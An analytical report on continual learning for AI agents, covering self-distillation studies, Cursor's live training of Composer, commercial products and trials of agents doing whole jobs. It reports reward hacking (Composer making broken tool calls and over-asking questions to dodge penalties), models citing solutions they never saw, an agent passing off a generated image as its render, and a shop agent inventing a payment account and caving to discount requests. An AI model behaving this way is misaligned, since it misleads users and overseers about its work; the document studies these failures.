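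The model first plays some games, then reads the records one at a time and writes down one or two general lessons from each. A copy of the model with these lessons in its context becomes the teacher, and self-distillation trains the model to play as the teacher would. The improved model then repeats the cycle. The company that trains the model needs only the records, so it never has to connect to the customer's systems.

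| How the model used its experience | Sokoban, 4 billion weights | Frozen Lake, 1.7 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| No experience | 7.5% | 7.3% |
| Lessons in the context | 18.2% | 23.8% |
| Lessons trained into the weights | 21.4% | 31.1% |

Dong and colleagues also tried raw Sokoban game records in place of lessons. Putting the records in the model's context raised its success rate to 10.9%, while training on them left it at 7.8%, almost where it began. This result is consistent with Patel's argument that a worker doesn't improve by memorising a transcript of every day.

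The trained models did better than the same models with the lessons in context. This is some of the most direct evidence for the strong claim, because training seems to have added something to the weights that the written lessons didn't provide. But the comparison is uneven, because the lessons came from 15 to 50 games, while each round of training used another 1,280 or 6,400. The extra games gave the model more practice at applying the lessons, which may explain the difference. The models are also very small and may be bad at following written advice. A better model might get more from the lessons, leaving less for training to add.

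Frozen Lake is also tiny. In its standard form, the start and goal are in opposite corners, leaving seven squares for the two holes and only 21 possible maps. If the researchers kept that layout, their 128 test maps must include many repeats and probably match maps from training.

The models stayed close to their original level on a separate test of following instructions. Models trained on the teacher's answers instead of their own got steadily worse. By the third round, the smallest model's responses in Frozen Lake were also about 30% shorter, so it played better with less reasoning.

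A model with 1.7 billion weights improved more with its own lessons than with a larger model's, perhaps because it couldn't carry out the strategies the larger one described. In the banking experiment, however, Mistral Large passed more tasks with the stronger model's notes than with its own. An office therefore can't assume that notes from the best available model will train a cheaper one well.

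### One hundred conversations, one attempt each

Work can rarely be reset, and Fallah, Naihin and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *CLaaS* (continual learning as a service) with this in mind. Their system sits behind an ordinary chat interface, collects conversations as they happen, and trains a LoRA add-on in the background. The serving software loads each new version without a restart.

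Their model, again Qwen3-8B, had to follow a set of complicated rules while another model tried to persuade it to break them. The attacking model adapted its tactics as Qwen3-8B improved, so the working conditions kept changing. Qwen3-8B trained on 100 scenarios, seeing each one once. A program judged whether it had followed the rules.

Each conversation stayed in a buffer, and the system could train on it again during as many as 50 later updates. This form of replay was meant to get more out of scarce experience as well as to prevent forgetting. Conversations can only be reused for so long, because the model that produced them has since changed. With one of the simpler training methods, results improved as the maximum age of conversations rose to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50, whereas self-distillation remained stable at 50.

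| Method | Success on later scenarios | Success on all scenarios at the end | Loss on earlier scenarios, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | 27.2% | – |
| Past examples in the context | 28.3% | 24.1% | 8.9 |
| PPO, which needs only scores | 37.6% | 49.0% | 5.4 |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 75.2% | 4.2 |

This experiment comes closer than the others to the way people learn at work. A model improved a lot from 100 experiences it couldn't repeat, against an opponent that kept changing. The result also suggests that a small add-on can hold useful lessons, which could lower costs because many customers could share one set of main weights.

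The 75.2% figure overstates how well the method would do on new work, because by the end the model had trained on all 100 scenarios. The 61.2% on scenarios it had not yet seen is a better guide. The researchers also compared self-distillation with a weak alternative, putting past examples in the context, which left the model slightly worse than no learning at all. They didn't compare it with well-written notes. They measured forgetting only on earlier scenarios of the same kind, so their test would not have detected the loss of other skills, such as writing a polite letter.

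Fallah and colleagues also adjusted the training settings by hand for each method. This normally means running the same experience several times with different settings and keeping the best. A laboratory can do that with 100 scenarios, but an office can't repeat its first quarter of work to test how fast its agent should learn.

### Models that stop checking their work

Most of these tests used models that answer fairly directly. The strongest current models reason at length first and often notice and correct their own mistakes as they go. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) found that self-distillation can damage this ability.

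Five such models, with between 1.7 and 8 billion weights, trained on 15,000 mathematics problems for which the teacher could see full solutions. All five then did worse on 90 competition problems. The smallest model's score fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, while the least affected model's score fell by less than one percentage point.

Showing the teacher the solution seems to cause the harm. A teacher that has the answer doesn't need words such as "wait", "but" and "maybe", so it gives them lower probabilities. In one example from Kaur and colleagues, a larger teacher rated "but" over 300,000 times less likely than the student had, even though the student's attempt went on to reach the right answer. The student learns to write as confidently as the teacher without having the solution. After training, the models produced fewer words that signal doubt or checking, and their long answers became shorter.

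Several comparisons support this explanation. The smallest model improved to 39.2% when it learned from a larger teacher that couldn't see the solution, but fell to 35.0% when the same teacher could see it. Showing the teacher only the final answer did less damage than showing it every step. When answers had to be short, the trained models did as well as before or better, so the loss appeared only when they had room to reason at length. Kaur and colleagues say they haven't proved the cause, and they tested only mathematics.

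A full demonstration usually teaches a learner more than a hint does, but it may do more harm when used as a teacher's context. A supervisor's one-line comment about forklifts is closer to a hint, so it may do less harm. An agent trained on hundreds of perfectly completed files might learn to complete files quickly and stop checking whether an invoice is missing a page, although nobody has tested this.

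*Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a second fault, in which trained models sometimes justify a step by citing a reference solution they can't see. An accounts agent might write "as the supervisor confirmed" when she had confirmed nothing, which would be a serious problem in an audit. The paper's remedy changes the teacher's internal signals while it scores the student, so that the teacher refers to the solution less and tolerates second thoughts more. Both faults returned to the levels of the untrained model. Accuracy was better than with ordinary self-distillation, but that is a weak comparison because ordinary self-distillation had made such models worse than no training.

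### Layers at different speeds, dreaming and a controller

More speculative proposals would change the model's design or the source of its experience. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes blocks of memory that update at different speeds, filling the gap between a context that changes with every token and weights that stay fixed. In an accounts office, a fast block might track this week's dispute with a supplier while a slow one held the principles of bookkeeping. New events would be less likely to damage the slow block because it would seldom change. The experiments with Hope, a model built on this idea, cover language modelling, long documents and some continual-learning tasks, all far from office work.

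Patel cites EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari video games, as a precedent for "dreaming", in which a model practises in its own simulation of a workplace. He says it would probably beat a person at a new game if each had two hours to learn it. But it plays dozens of imagined games for every step of the real one, so it needs less real experience but more computing power. Patel suggests that developers could scale up this kind of practice as they have scaled up pretraining.

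The rules of an Atari game are simple and never change, so a program can learn to predict them from a little play. An office is much harder to imitate, as Patel says. Like the saleswoman's simulated buyers, a simulated supplier would only behave as the model already expects, so the model couldn't learn from it that a particular firm issues new numbers for old invoices. A modest form of the idea already works, in which the model invents only the exercises and the facts come from the real world. Lin and colleagues trained on machine-written variations of each passage, and Hübotter's slides describe a model that learns new facts by making up questions about an article and practising the answers.

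In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue that engineers now do much of the learning on the model's behalf by choosing the data, dividing training into stages and deciding what counts as success. They want the AI to direct more of its own training, using three systems. The first would learn by observing, which scales well but doesn't show the learner what information to look for next, and the learner can mistake correlation for cause. The second would learn by acting, which can reveal causes but takes many attempts. The third would decide when to use each and which data to learn from, much as a toddler with a new toy may copy another child or just start pressing buttons. They suggest developing these systems through a process modelled on evolution, in which an outer round of training adjusts the starting point for each learner's lifetime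 of learning.

This is a plan without results, but it identifies work that people did in every experiment described here. For example, researchers chose which conversations the CLaaS model trained on, how long to keep them and how large each update should be. A system that learned a job by itself would have to make those choices and notice when an update had gone wrong.

### How far the results reach

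The main experiments differ in what the models learned from and in what the researchers checked for damage:

| Work | Largest model trained | What it learned from | Where the researchers looked for forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 1.3 billion weights | True statements and passages | General knowledge and common sense |
| Hübotter and colleagues | 8 billion | Error messages and its own correct solutions | Instructions, writing and general knowledge |
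| Dong and colleagues | 8 billion | Text messages from a game | Following instructions |
| Fallah and colleagues | 8 billion | A program's verdicts | Earlier scenarios of the same kind |
| Kaur and colleagues | 8 billion | Full solutions to mathematics problems | Competition mathematics only |

The small size of the models is probably the least serious limitation, because self-distillation relies on a model's ability to use feedback, and better models do this better. The results for thinking models are a reason not to assume that everything improves with scale, but they concern a particular kind of feedback, and researchers are already working on fixes.

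The quality of the feedback is a bigger problem. In all five cases, the feedback was accurate and either came promptly or was available from the start. No model had to learn from a supervisor who broke her own rule or a customer who left without giving a reason. Delayed feedback may be easier to handle than it seems. If a harness keeps the record of the clerk's double payment, it can add the refund notice as feedback in month four and have the model score the old decision. The model will have changed a good deal by then, and this kind of change disrupted training in CLaaS. Dong and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because the current model writes a new response to each stored situation. But something still has to connect the refund to the payment, and that depends on the model's ability to reason from its records.

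Self-distillation is also limited by what a model can learn in context. If a model can't work out from 200 old notices which suppliers are serious, it makes a poor teacher, and training will only write its poor judgement into the weights. Repeated rounds of training might get around this. Byrnes argued that a model can't build new ideas on top of one another within its context. If one round put the first idea into the weights, the next round could build on it. Dong and colleagues' models did keep improving from round to round, but only at puzzles with a handful of rules.

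It is also unclear how quickly a model can learn this way. Hübotter wants four things from a learning method. In his slides, he ticks off good performance, little forgetting and the ability to use raw data, but puts a question mark beside learning from few examples. The CLaaS result from one hundred conversations is encouraging, but the conversations all covered much the same lesson. The clerk, by contrast, learned the forklift rule from three corrections while learning dozens of other things, several of which came up only once.

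The experiments were also short. A one-point loss on unrelated tests is easy to accept after one course of training, but an agent that updated its weights every week would go through 26 rounds in six months. The loss might level off, or it might grow until the agent could no longer do work it had done well on its first day. Thinking Machines' repairs could help, provided the office knew which abilities to test.

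## Products that already learn from use

Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has trained its model, Composer, on how programmers respond to the model's work, and has released new versions as often as every five hours. This is the clearest public example of a commercial language model whose weights keep changing because of ordinary use.

Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and that the program became Grok Build on 30 November. Cursor described its live training before the sale, and its published gains are for an older model, Composer 1.5.

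### A model that learned when to suggest nothing

Cursor first used live training on Tab, a simpler model that predicts a programmer's next edit. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or keeps typing to ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, put the traffic at more than 400 million requests a day. They explain the reward with a simplified example, in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a chance *p* of being accepted, then

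expected reward = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only if *p* is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show only suggestions above that threshold.

The method needs responses to the current version of the model, so Cursor had to release each version, collect responses and train again quickly. It got this cycle down to between 1.5 and 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If programmers worked at the same pace, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) but had fewer to reject. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejected suggestions would have fallen from 70 to about 49 for every 100 that the old model showed.

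### How Composer learns from programmers

Composer takes on larger tasks, for which it reads files, runs commands and edits code. Like other coding models, it does most of its training in practice environments. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explained why they added live training. An imitation of a programmer's computer can be very accurate, but it is much harder to imitate the programmer. The live process works like this:

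1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and collects billions of tokens of their interactions with it.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. A training step adjusts all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own benchmark, CursorBench, to look for significant losses of ability.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

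The cycle takes about five hours. Even with fresh data, the rewards are noisy, and Jackson and colleagues need large batches to make progress.

Cursor measured the effect of live training on Composer with A/B tests, which give different versions of the model to different users. Composer's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied messages, and the model responded 10.3% faster. This is a good way to measure what live training adds, because both versions do real work for similar users. It resembles comparing an agent that keeps its experience with one that a tester resets.

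The gains look modest, though. If 80% of edits had stayed in the code before, a relative rise of 2.28% would bring this to just under 82%. Jackson and colleagues don't report starting rates, margins of error, or how many updates the gains took.

For a later model, Composer 2.5, Cursor also used a form of self-distillation. When the model called the wrong tool, Cursor inserted a reminder of the available tools at that point and trained the model towards the choice it would have made with the reminder. Cursor did this in an ordinary training run, not on live use, but it shows that the method has been applied to a commercial model as well as to small laboratory models.

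### Rewards that taught the wrong lesson

Live training also taught Composer two bad habits. The first was making broken tool calls, such as a badly formed command to open a file. Cursor originally left attempts with broken calls out of the training data, so they earned neither a reward nor a penalty. If a success earned 1 and a failure −1, an attempt with valid calls on a task with a 20% chance of success would earn −0.6 on average. Training therefore made failures with valid calls less likely, and broken calls took their place. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

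The second habit was asking too many questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it lost nothing for code it didn't write. On risky tasks, it began asking the user to clarify the request instead of editing. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start work. Jackson and colleagues noticed the change through their monitoring and altered the reward. They say the rate of editing would otherwise have fallen steeply.

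In both cases, doing nothing scored zero, which was better than trying something that would probably fail. Tab's reward is deliberately designed the same way. A rule that works well for suggestions can therefore ruin an agent that people expect to finish a task.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely in live training but harder to get away with, because real users complain when the work doesn't get done. They treat each exploit as a bug report. This is convincing for faults that users notice, such as an agent that keeps asking questions, but less so for mistakes that look fine at first. If a programmer keeps a faulty edit and finds the bug a month later, the training has already rewarded the edit. The clerk's double payment would have looked like good work for about three months.

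An agent can also win approval by being agreeable. A clerk who queries every odd invoice may annoy a supervisor more than one who pays them all promptly. An agent rewarded for the supervisor's satisfaction could learn to pay odd invoices without querying them.

### Three products under one name

Companies use "continual learning" and similar phrases for at least three kinds of product:

| What the product does | Example | What changes | What becomes of a correction about a forklift |
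|---|---|---|---|
| Remembers a user or project | ChatGPT's memory; Cursor Projects | Stored text | The agent can use it in the same office |
| Improves one model for everybody | Cursor Tab; Composer | A shared set of weights | It joins a huge number of other signals |
| Adapts a model to one kind of work | Trajectory's service for Harvey and Rogo | A company's own version of a model | It may help if many users make similar corrections |

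Memory is by far the most common way for products to learn from use, and it doesn't change the model's weights. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can all carry details from one chat to another, and coding agents do the same with their instruction files. Cursor Projects, a workspace for long programming jobs, keeps context over months of work and shares it among its agents, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *Cursor lance Projects en version bêta*.

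Trajectory, a startup with 18 employees, comes closest to selling training for a particular role. UA.News' *Trajectory startup raises $45M in Series A round* explains that a business connects an openly available model to its own product and collects feedback on the results, and Trajectory uses that feedback to retrain the model. Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, and Rogo, which makes them for financial analysts, use the service. Pulse 2.0's *Trajectory Raises $15 Million To Build A Platform For Continual Learning* reports that the training data can include every correction, edit and retry, and that the company said some of these systems were already in production.

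In May 2026, Trajectory updated its models once a week and left them fixed in between. *Former Google and Apple Researchers Launch a Startup* objects that this isn't continual learning in the traditional sense. The weekly schedule matters little under the definition used for jobs, since a clerk who took a week to absorb a correction would still be useful. MediaPost reports that Trajectory hopes to update its models every hour or after every interaction.

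A more serious limitation is that the model may learn an occupation, or part of one, but would still have to learn each firm's habits some other way. Harvey sells to many law firms, so a model trained on the use of its product may get better at reviewing contracts in general without learning how one partner wants them reviewed. The claims that these models approach the standard of experienced lawyers and analysts also come from Trajectory itself.

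In a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters, Schwarz and his co-authors use "Continual Learning" even more loosely, to mean an institution's further training of an openly available model. Such training could be a single project that ends before anybody uses the resulting model.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't appear to sell an assistant whose weights keep changing with use. Google's cloud service lets customers train small add-ons for Gemini, but the training happens only when a customer orders it. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* covers a method that Google researchers presented in October 2026, in which a model regularly stops taking input and "sleeps". During sleep, software moves what the model picked up in use into new sets of weights, and the model then practises on examples it has generated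 itself. In one test, the model learned to translate unfamiliar languages one after another and lost almost none of its ability in the earlier ones. Google hasn't said that any product uses the method.

### From code edits to invoices

Coding suits live training because feedback comes quickly and in very large amounts. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit. The feedback is also partly checkable, since code may fail to run or fail a test, and programmers can delete edits they dislike. Cursor owns the editor, so it can see what happens to the model's edits without asking users.

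A maker of accounting software could copy much of this approach. Its program already records when an agent assigns a bill to "repairs" and a supervisor changes it to "equipment". The company could reward the agent for entries that remain unchanged after the month-end checks, just as Cursor measures whether edits stay in the code. Thousands of customers would provide plenty of data on common suppliers and ordinary mistakes, and a shared model trained on it would probably get better at routine invoices.

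Survival is a weaker sign of correctness in accounting than in software, because a serious error often crashes a program, while a wrong entry can stay in a ledger for years. If nobody checks most entries, most of the wrong ones will survive.

A single office also produces far less data. At roughly 100,000 tokens a day, a clerk would need 40 years to produce a billion tokens, while Cursor collects billions for each update. Training on richer feedback can require far less data, as it did for Fallah and colleagues, but their model had to learn only one kind of lesson.

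Pooling data from many offices won't help with local rules. If a software company collects a million entries a day, the supervisor's three forklift corrections will have almost no effect on the shared model. They might also be wrong for other firms.

Longer assignments will make feedback rarer in coding as well. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background and hear from the user only every few hours, or less often. They think this feedback will be clearer because the user will judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. Cursor's problem would then be more like the clerk's, though feedback would still arrive after hours rather than months.

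### Confidential records and conflicting rules

A ledger contains salaries, debts and disputes with suppliers. If a developer trains a shared model on it, the model may memorise some of these details and reproduce them in its output to another customer. The records an accounting firm handles belong to its clients, who may never have agreed to the training.

One way round this is to learn from an agent's failures without training on the customer's records. In *Continual Learning*, a talk published by Sequoia Capital, Trajectory co-founder Arjun Karanam discusses how companies might do this. For example, a developer could notice that its agents often pay reissued invoices twice, then train the model on invented examples. This should work for mistakes that many offices make, but the invented examples would leave out details specific to each office, such as the name of the supplier in a dispute.

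A lesson learned at one firm can cause errors at another, even if it contains no confidential information. Suppose 70% of firms record cheap tools as supplies and 30% record them as equipment. A model that has learned from every firm's corrections, but can't tell which firm it is working for, will do best by always choosing supplies, and will be wrong at the other 30% of firms. A line in each firm's notes would solve the problem, provided the model reads and follows it.

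The alternative is to give each customer separate weights. This keeps customers' records apart and, if a customer produces enough data, lets the model learn that customer's own rules. Storage needn't cost much, because the separate weights can be a small add-on, which Transformer compares in size to a short phone video. Staff time could cost more. If a supervisor paid $50 an hour spent an hour each week checking the new version, that would cost the customer $2,600 a year. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues were exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, but they reported no results.

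A customer with its own weights also has to replace them when a better model comes out. Trajectory handles this by repeating the training. According to ZenML, Trajectory adapted Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra to legal work after doing the same with an earlier Nemotron model. A business that keeps its training data can therefore avoid losing everything it taught the old model, which was Goedecke's fear, but it has to pay for the training again and check the result.

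### Testing a model that has already changed

At one update every five hours, a model could go through 144 versions in 30 days. If an outside laboratory took two weeks to test one version for dangerous abilities, its results would be about 67 versions out of date. Cursor's own tests can keep up because they are automatic, but they mainly measure losses of coding ability. They would detect a new, unwanted ability only if someone had included a test for it.

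Small losses can also build up unnoticed. If each new version scores a fifth of a point lower than the last, and the developer compares only those two, every update may pass. After 50 updates, the model will be 10 points worse. The developer can catch the decline by also comparing every version with the same fixed model.

Frequent updates also make late feedback harder to use. By the time the clerk's refund arrived, a model on Cursor's schedule could have changed more than 400 times. *Scaling up Continual Learning* (AI Engineer, 2026) reports that Trajectory, which is working on this problem, has extended self-distillation to interactions with older versions of a model. The company's co-founder Ronak Malde says there that difficulties remain, especially on long tasks with many tool calls. For example, trained models can refer to hints they were never shown.

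A slower schedule, such as weekly updates, would give a company several days to test each version and have a person approve its release. A bank or an auditor may prefer this even if hourly updates would make the model learn faster.

For people outside the company, the main problem may be that they don't know when a model has changed. Search Engine Journal notes that Google's sleep method could alter what a model knows about a business without any announcement. An employer would face the same uncertainty if its agent handled payments correctly in March and differently in April. The employer could ask the supplier for a record of every version and the right to return to an earlier one, although returning would also remove whatever the agent had learned since.

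### The forecasts by Amodei and Douglas

Dario Amodei has said that continual learning may be easier than it seems, but he gave no date or test, so the claim can't be proved wrong by the end of 2026. Cursor, a small company, gave the claim some support by improving a commercial model with fairly standard reinforcement learning and a fast way to release updates. But Cursor had an unusually large supply of quick feedback, and the hard part of continual learning is learning without such feedback.

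His colleague Sholto Douglas did give 2026 as the date for a "satisfying" solution. Whether he was right depends on what counts as satisfying. If it is enough for an agent to keep useful notes, coding agents already did this before 2026. If the weights of one shared model must improve through use, Cursor has done it.

Neither would satisfy an employer who wanted an AI accounts clerk. A fair test would put an agent in one real job for several months, with the feedback a new employee gets. By the end, the agent should do better on new work than a copy that has the same documents but has been reset. It should also keep its earlier abilities, and no engineer should have to adjust its training by hand during the test. No company appears to have published such a result by the end of November 2026.

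Douglas's prediction therefore looks likely to fail by this standard, although a laboratory could have a system it hasn't shown anyone. Dwarkesh Patel's forecast for 2026 was safer because it required only a product that its maker called continual learning, which is what Trajectory calls its product.

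## What attempts at complete jobs show

Researchers have given agents several kinds of work that people are normally paid to do, including freelance projects, a small shop and a research paper. The agents failed at most of them. Patel argues that whole jobs require learning from experience, but these failures support that argument only if the agents failed because they couldn't learn.

### Freelance projects

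*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on the site Upwork, had already completed. The projects range from floor plans and 3D models to animated advertisements and data analysis. They took the professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200. The means were 29 hours and $633. An agent gets the same brief and files as the professional. Three evaluators then compare the agent's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work.

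When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports scores of 15.8% (38 of the 240 projects) for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the new results to July 2026. Clark and The Decoder both give the top score as 16.1%, so the center seems to have revised it slightly.

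Better models probably explain only part of the rise. Brand and Burnham (2026) report in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the relevant software. In the latest round, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised each draft as a demanding client might. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models, because it costs more to run.

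In 2025, evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36%, corrupted files in 18% and inconsistencies in 15%. One agent delivered an 8-second video where the client wanted 8 minutes. The newer agents fail less crudely. Fable 5 designed an engagement ring that looked good, but evaluators found flaws in the prongs that hold the stone. GPT-5.5 submitted a malformed 3D model of a redesigned bathroom, with an attractive picture that was supposed to show the model but came from an image generator.

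These failures have little to do with local knowledge, because Mazeika and colleagues made sure each brief and its files contained everything a worker needed. They left out projects that required talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Each project is separate, so an agent can't get to know a client over several commissions. The critic gives it feedback within a project, but nothing carries over to the next.

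The best score therefore rose sixfold in less than a year without any on-the-job learning. This supports Greenblatt's view, quoted in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, that something other than a lack of such learning limits AI on most useful tasks. But the benchmark can't measure how much learning would matter once an agent is competent, because its design removes most of what an agent could learn. Brand and Burnham think even very high scores would mean people delegate more of their work, not that AI could replace them.

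A longer project isn't necessarily more like a job. One of the longest freelance projects in the Center for AI Safety's study, a 3D model and five animations for a pair of earbuds, took a person 60 hours, but it was still one assignment with one brief. Longer projects aren't always harder for AI, either. In its Economic Index for January 2026, Anthropic found that Claude succeeded less often at tasks that would take a person longer, but the Center for AI Safety found no such decline in freelance projects. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they struggle to transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

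### A shop in an office

The agent in Anthropic's *Project Vend* had more opportunity to learn. In spring 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by chat, while people from Andon Labs, an AI safety company, filled the fridge. The shop's full history wouldn't fit in the model's context window, so the agent had tools for keeping notes.

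The shop lost money. The agent sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a time it told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind.

The agent also gave almost everybody a discount. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. The agent agreed and announced it would end discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic concluded that the agent didn't reliably learn from its mistakes.

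This is close to Patel's complaint, because the agent received and understood a clear correction but soon went back to its old behaviour. Anthropic doesn't say whether the agent had saved the new policy in its notes, so it may have forgotten the policy, or remembered it and given in to the next customer anyway. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to please. If so, the agent needed to overcome a habit already in its weights.

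The follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase that went much better, with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The agent got a customer database and could always see what it had paid for its stock. It also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with a loss became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Better instructions helped reduce the discounts, although customers had also grown tired of asking for them.

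Anthropic compares the new procedures to institutional memory, but people had done most of the learning. They watched the agent quote prices that were too low, worked out why and wrote a procedure to prevent it. The accounts clerk, by contrast, did all of this herself when she found that she had paid a bill twice. But nobody trained a special model for the shop. Once people had worked out the lessons, they could put many of them into text and ordinary software, which is evidence against the claim that such lessons must be trained into a model's weights.

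Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period and never ran a copy of the agent without its notes, so we cannot tell how much the agent's own experience contributed. One change, adding a second agent as chief executive, may have done harm. The second agent cut discounts by about 80%, but it tripled refunds and doubled store credits.

Most of the later failures were errors of judgement. Both agents were ready to agree on a price for onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. When staff voted on a name for the chief executive agent, one employee convinced the shopkeeper, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had chosen "Big Dawg". The employee then suggested changing the name to "Big Mihir", after a colleague, and the shopkeeper mistakenly announced that Mihir himself had won the job of chief executive.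 Many customers were trying to trick the shopkeeper, which made the test harder than running a normal shop. But Anthropic says the agents still needed a great deal of human support, including in situations like these.

### Two research papers

AI research should suit language models better than selling snacks, since it takes place almost entirely on computers. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers hadn't yet been published, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had changed in character. The researchers who had worked on each question graded the agents' results as they would a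 conference submission.

Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and separate funds for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed earlier work, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the 11 colleagues who gave a prediction expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

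But the original authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started with reasonable ideas, some similar to their own first attempts, but had abandoned them after weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and chose its approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then spent its remaining 110 hours on a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for didn't work. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

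The agents also had plenty of criticism to learn from. A separate copy of the model reviewed their drafts, never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds, and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, but neither went back to find a better approach. The feedback was prompt, detailed and in words, so its quality can't fully explain why they didn't. However, the reviews mixed serious objections with trivial ones, and both agents gave too much weight to an outside reviewing program that was more favourable.

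Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or an inability to let go of an idea. They also cite an Epoch AI test that bears more directly on learning, in which leading models played a complex board game 30 times and didn't improve, even though they could write down lessons between games.

A software fault forced one agent to restart its session 14 times and the other five times, and each agent lost some of what it had accumulated at every restart. Their papers were about equally bad. If experience had been helping the agents a lot, the one that lost more of it might have done noticeably worse. This is no more than a hint, because there were only two agents and they worked on different questions.

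The main result is also based on very few cases. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they had their own preferred answers. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. In a repeat of one question, GPT-5.6 Sol showed similar failings, except that it spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

More importantly for the question of learning, each agent wrote only one paper, so the study didn't test whether agents improve with experience. A new doctoral student might get the same scores for her first paper and write a much better one by her fifth.

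### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated research intern. It uses the term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and work with less supervision.

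These claims are compatible with the two rejected papers, since the agents in that study could also do well-defined work, such as running an experiment, but had trouble deciding which experiments were worth running. However, OpenAI's "intern" needs a lot of help even with defined tasks. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful agent tasks that lasted four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% on their own.

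OpenAI also reports 3.1 days of agent work for each day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. OpenAI's definition leaves out the main reason to hire a human intern, which is that she may become a good researcher.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading. The figure is a share of the work, so it could rise a lot without AI taking over any one researcher's job. Anthropic released several new models between February and August, so the increase doesn't show that any of them got better through experience.

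The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the company's engineers now struggle to review code as fast as Claude writes it. As in the accounts office, the work that people still have to do limits the total gain.

### Sorting the failures

An agent can fail because it lacks local knowledge, doesn't improve after correction, can't see or use its tools well, makes careless errors, or has poor judgement. Only the first two bear directly on Patel's argument. The studies contain examples of most of these:

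| Kind of failure | Freelance projects | Shop | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing local knowledge | Excluded by the design | Not knowing who could appoint a chief executive | Little sign of it |
| No improvement after correction | Hardly tested | Discounts returned within days | Same approach after repeated rejections |
| Weak perception or tool use | Malformed 3D models | Poor search and record-keeping tools at first | Little sign of it |
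| Unreliability | Missing parts and corrupted files | An invented payment account | Broken rules on length and time |
| Poor judgement | A generated picture in place of a real render | The onion contract | Good ideas abandoned after weak tests |

The sorting is rough, since one incident can have several causes. The shopkeeper's mistake was also one of judgement, because an employee who didn't know how her company chose its chief executive would still have asked for evidence of a vote. The research agents also had to use judgement to see from the reviews that they needed a new approach.

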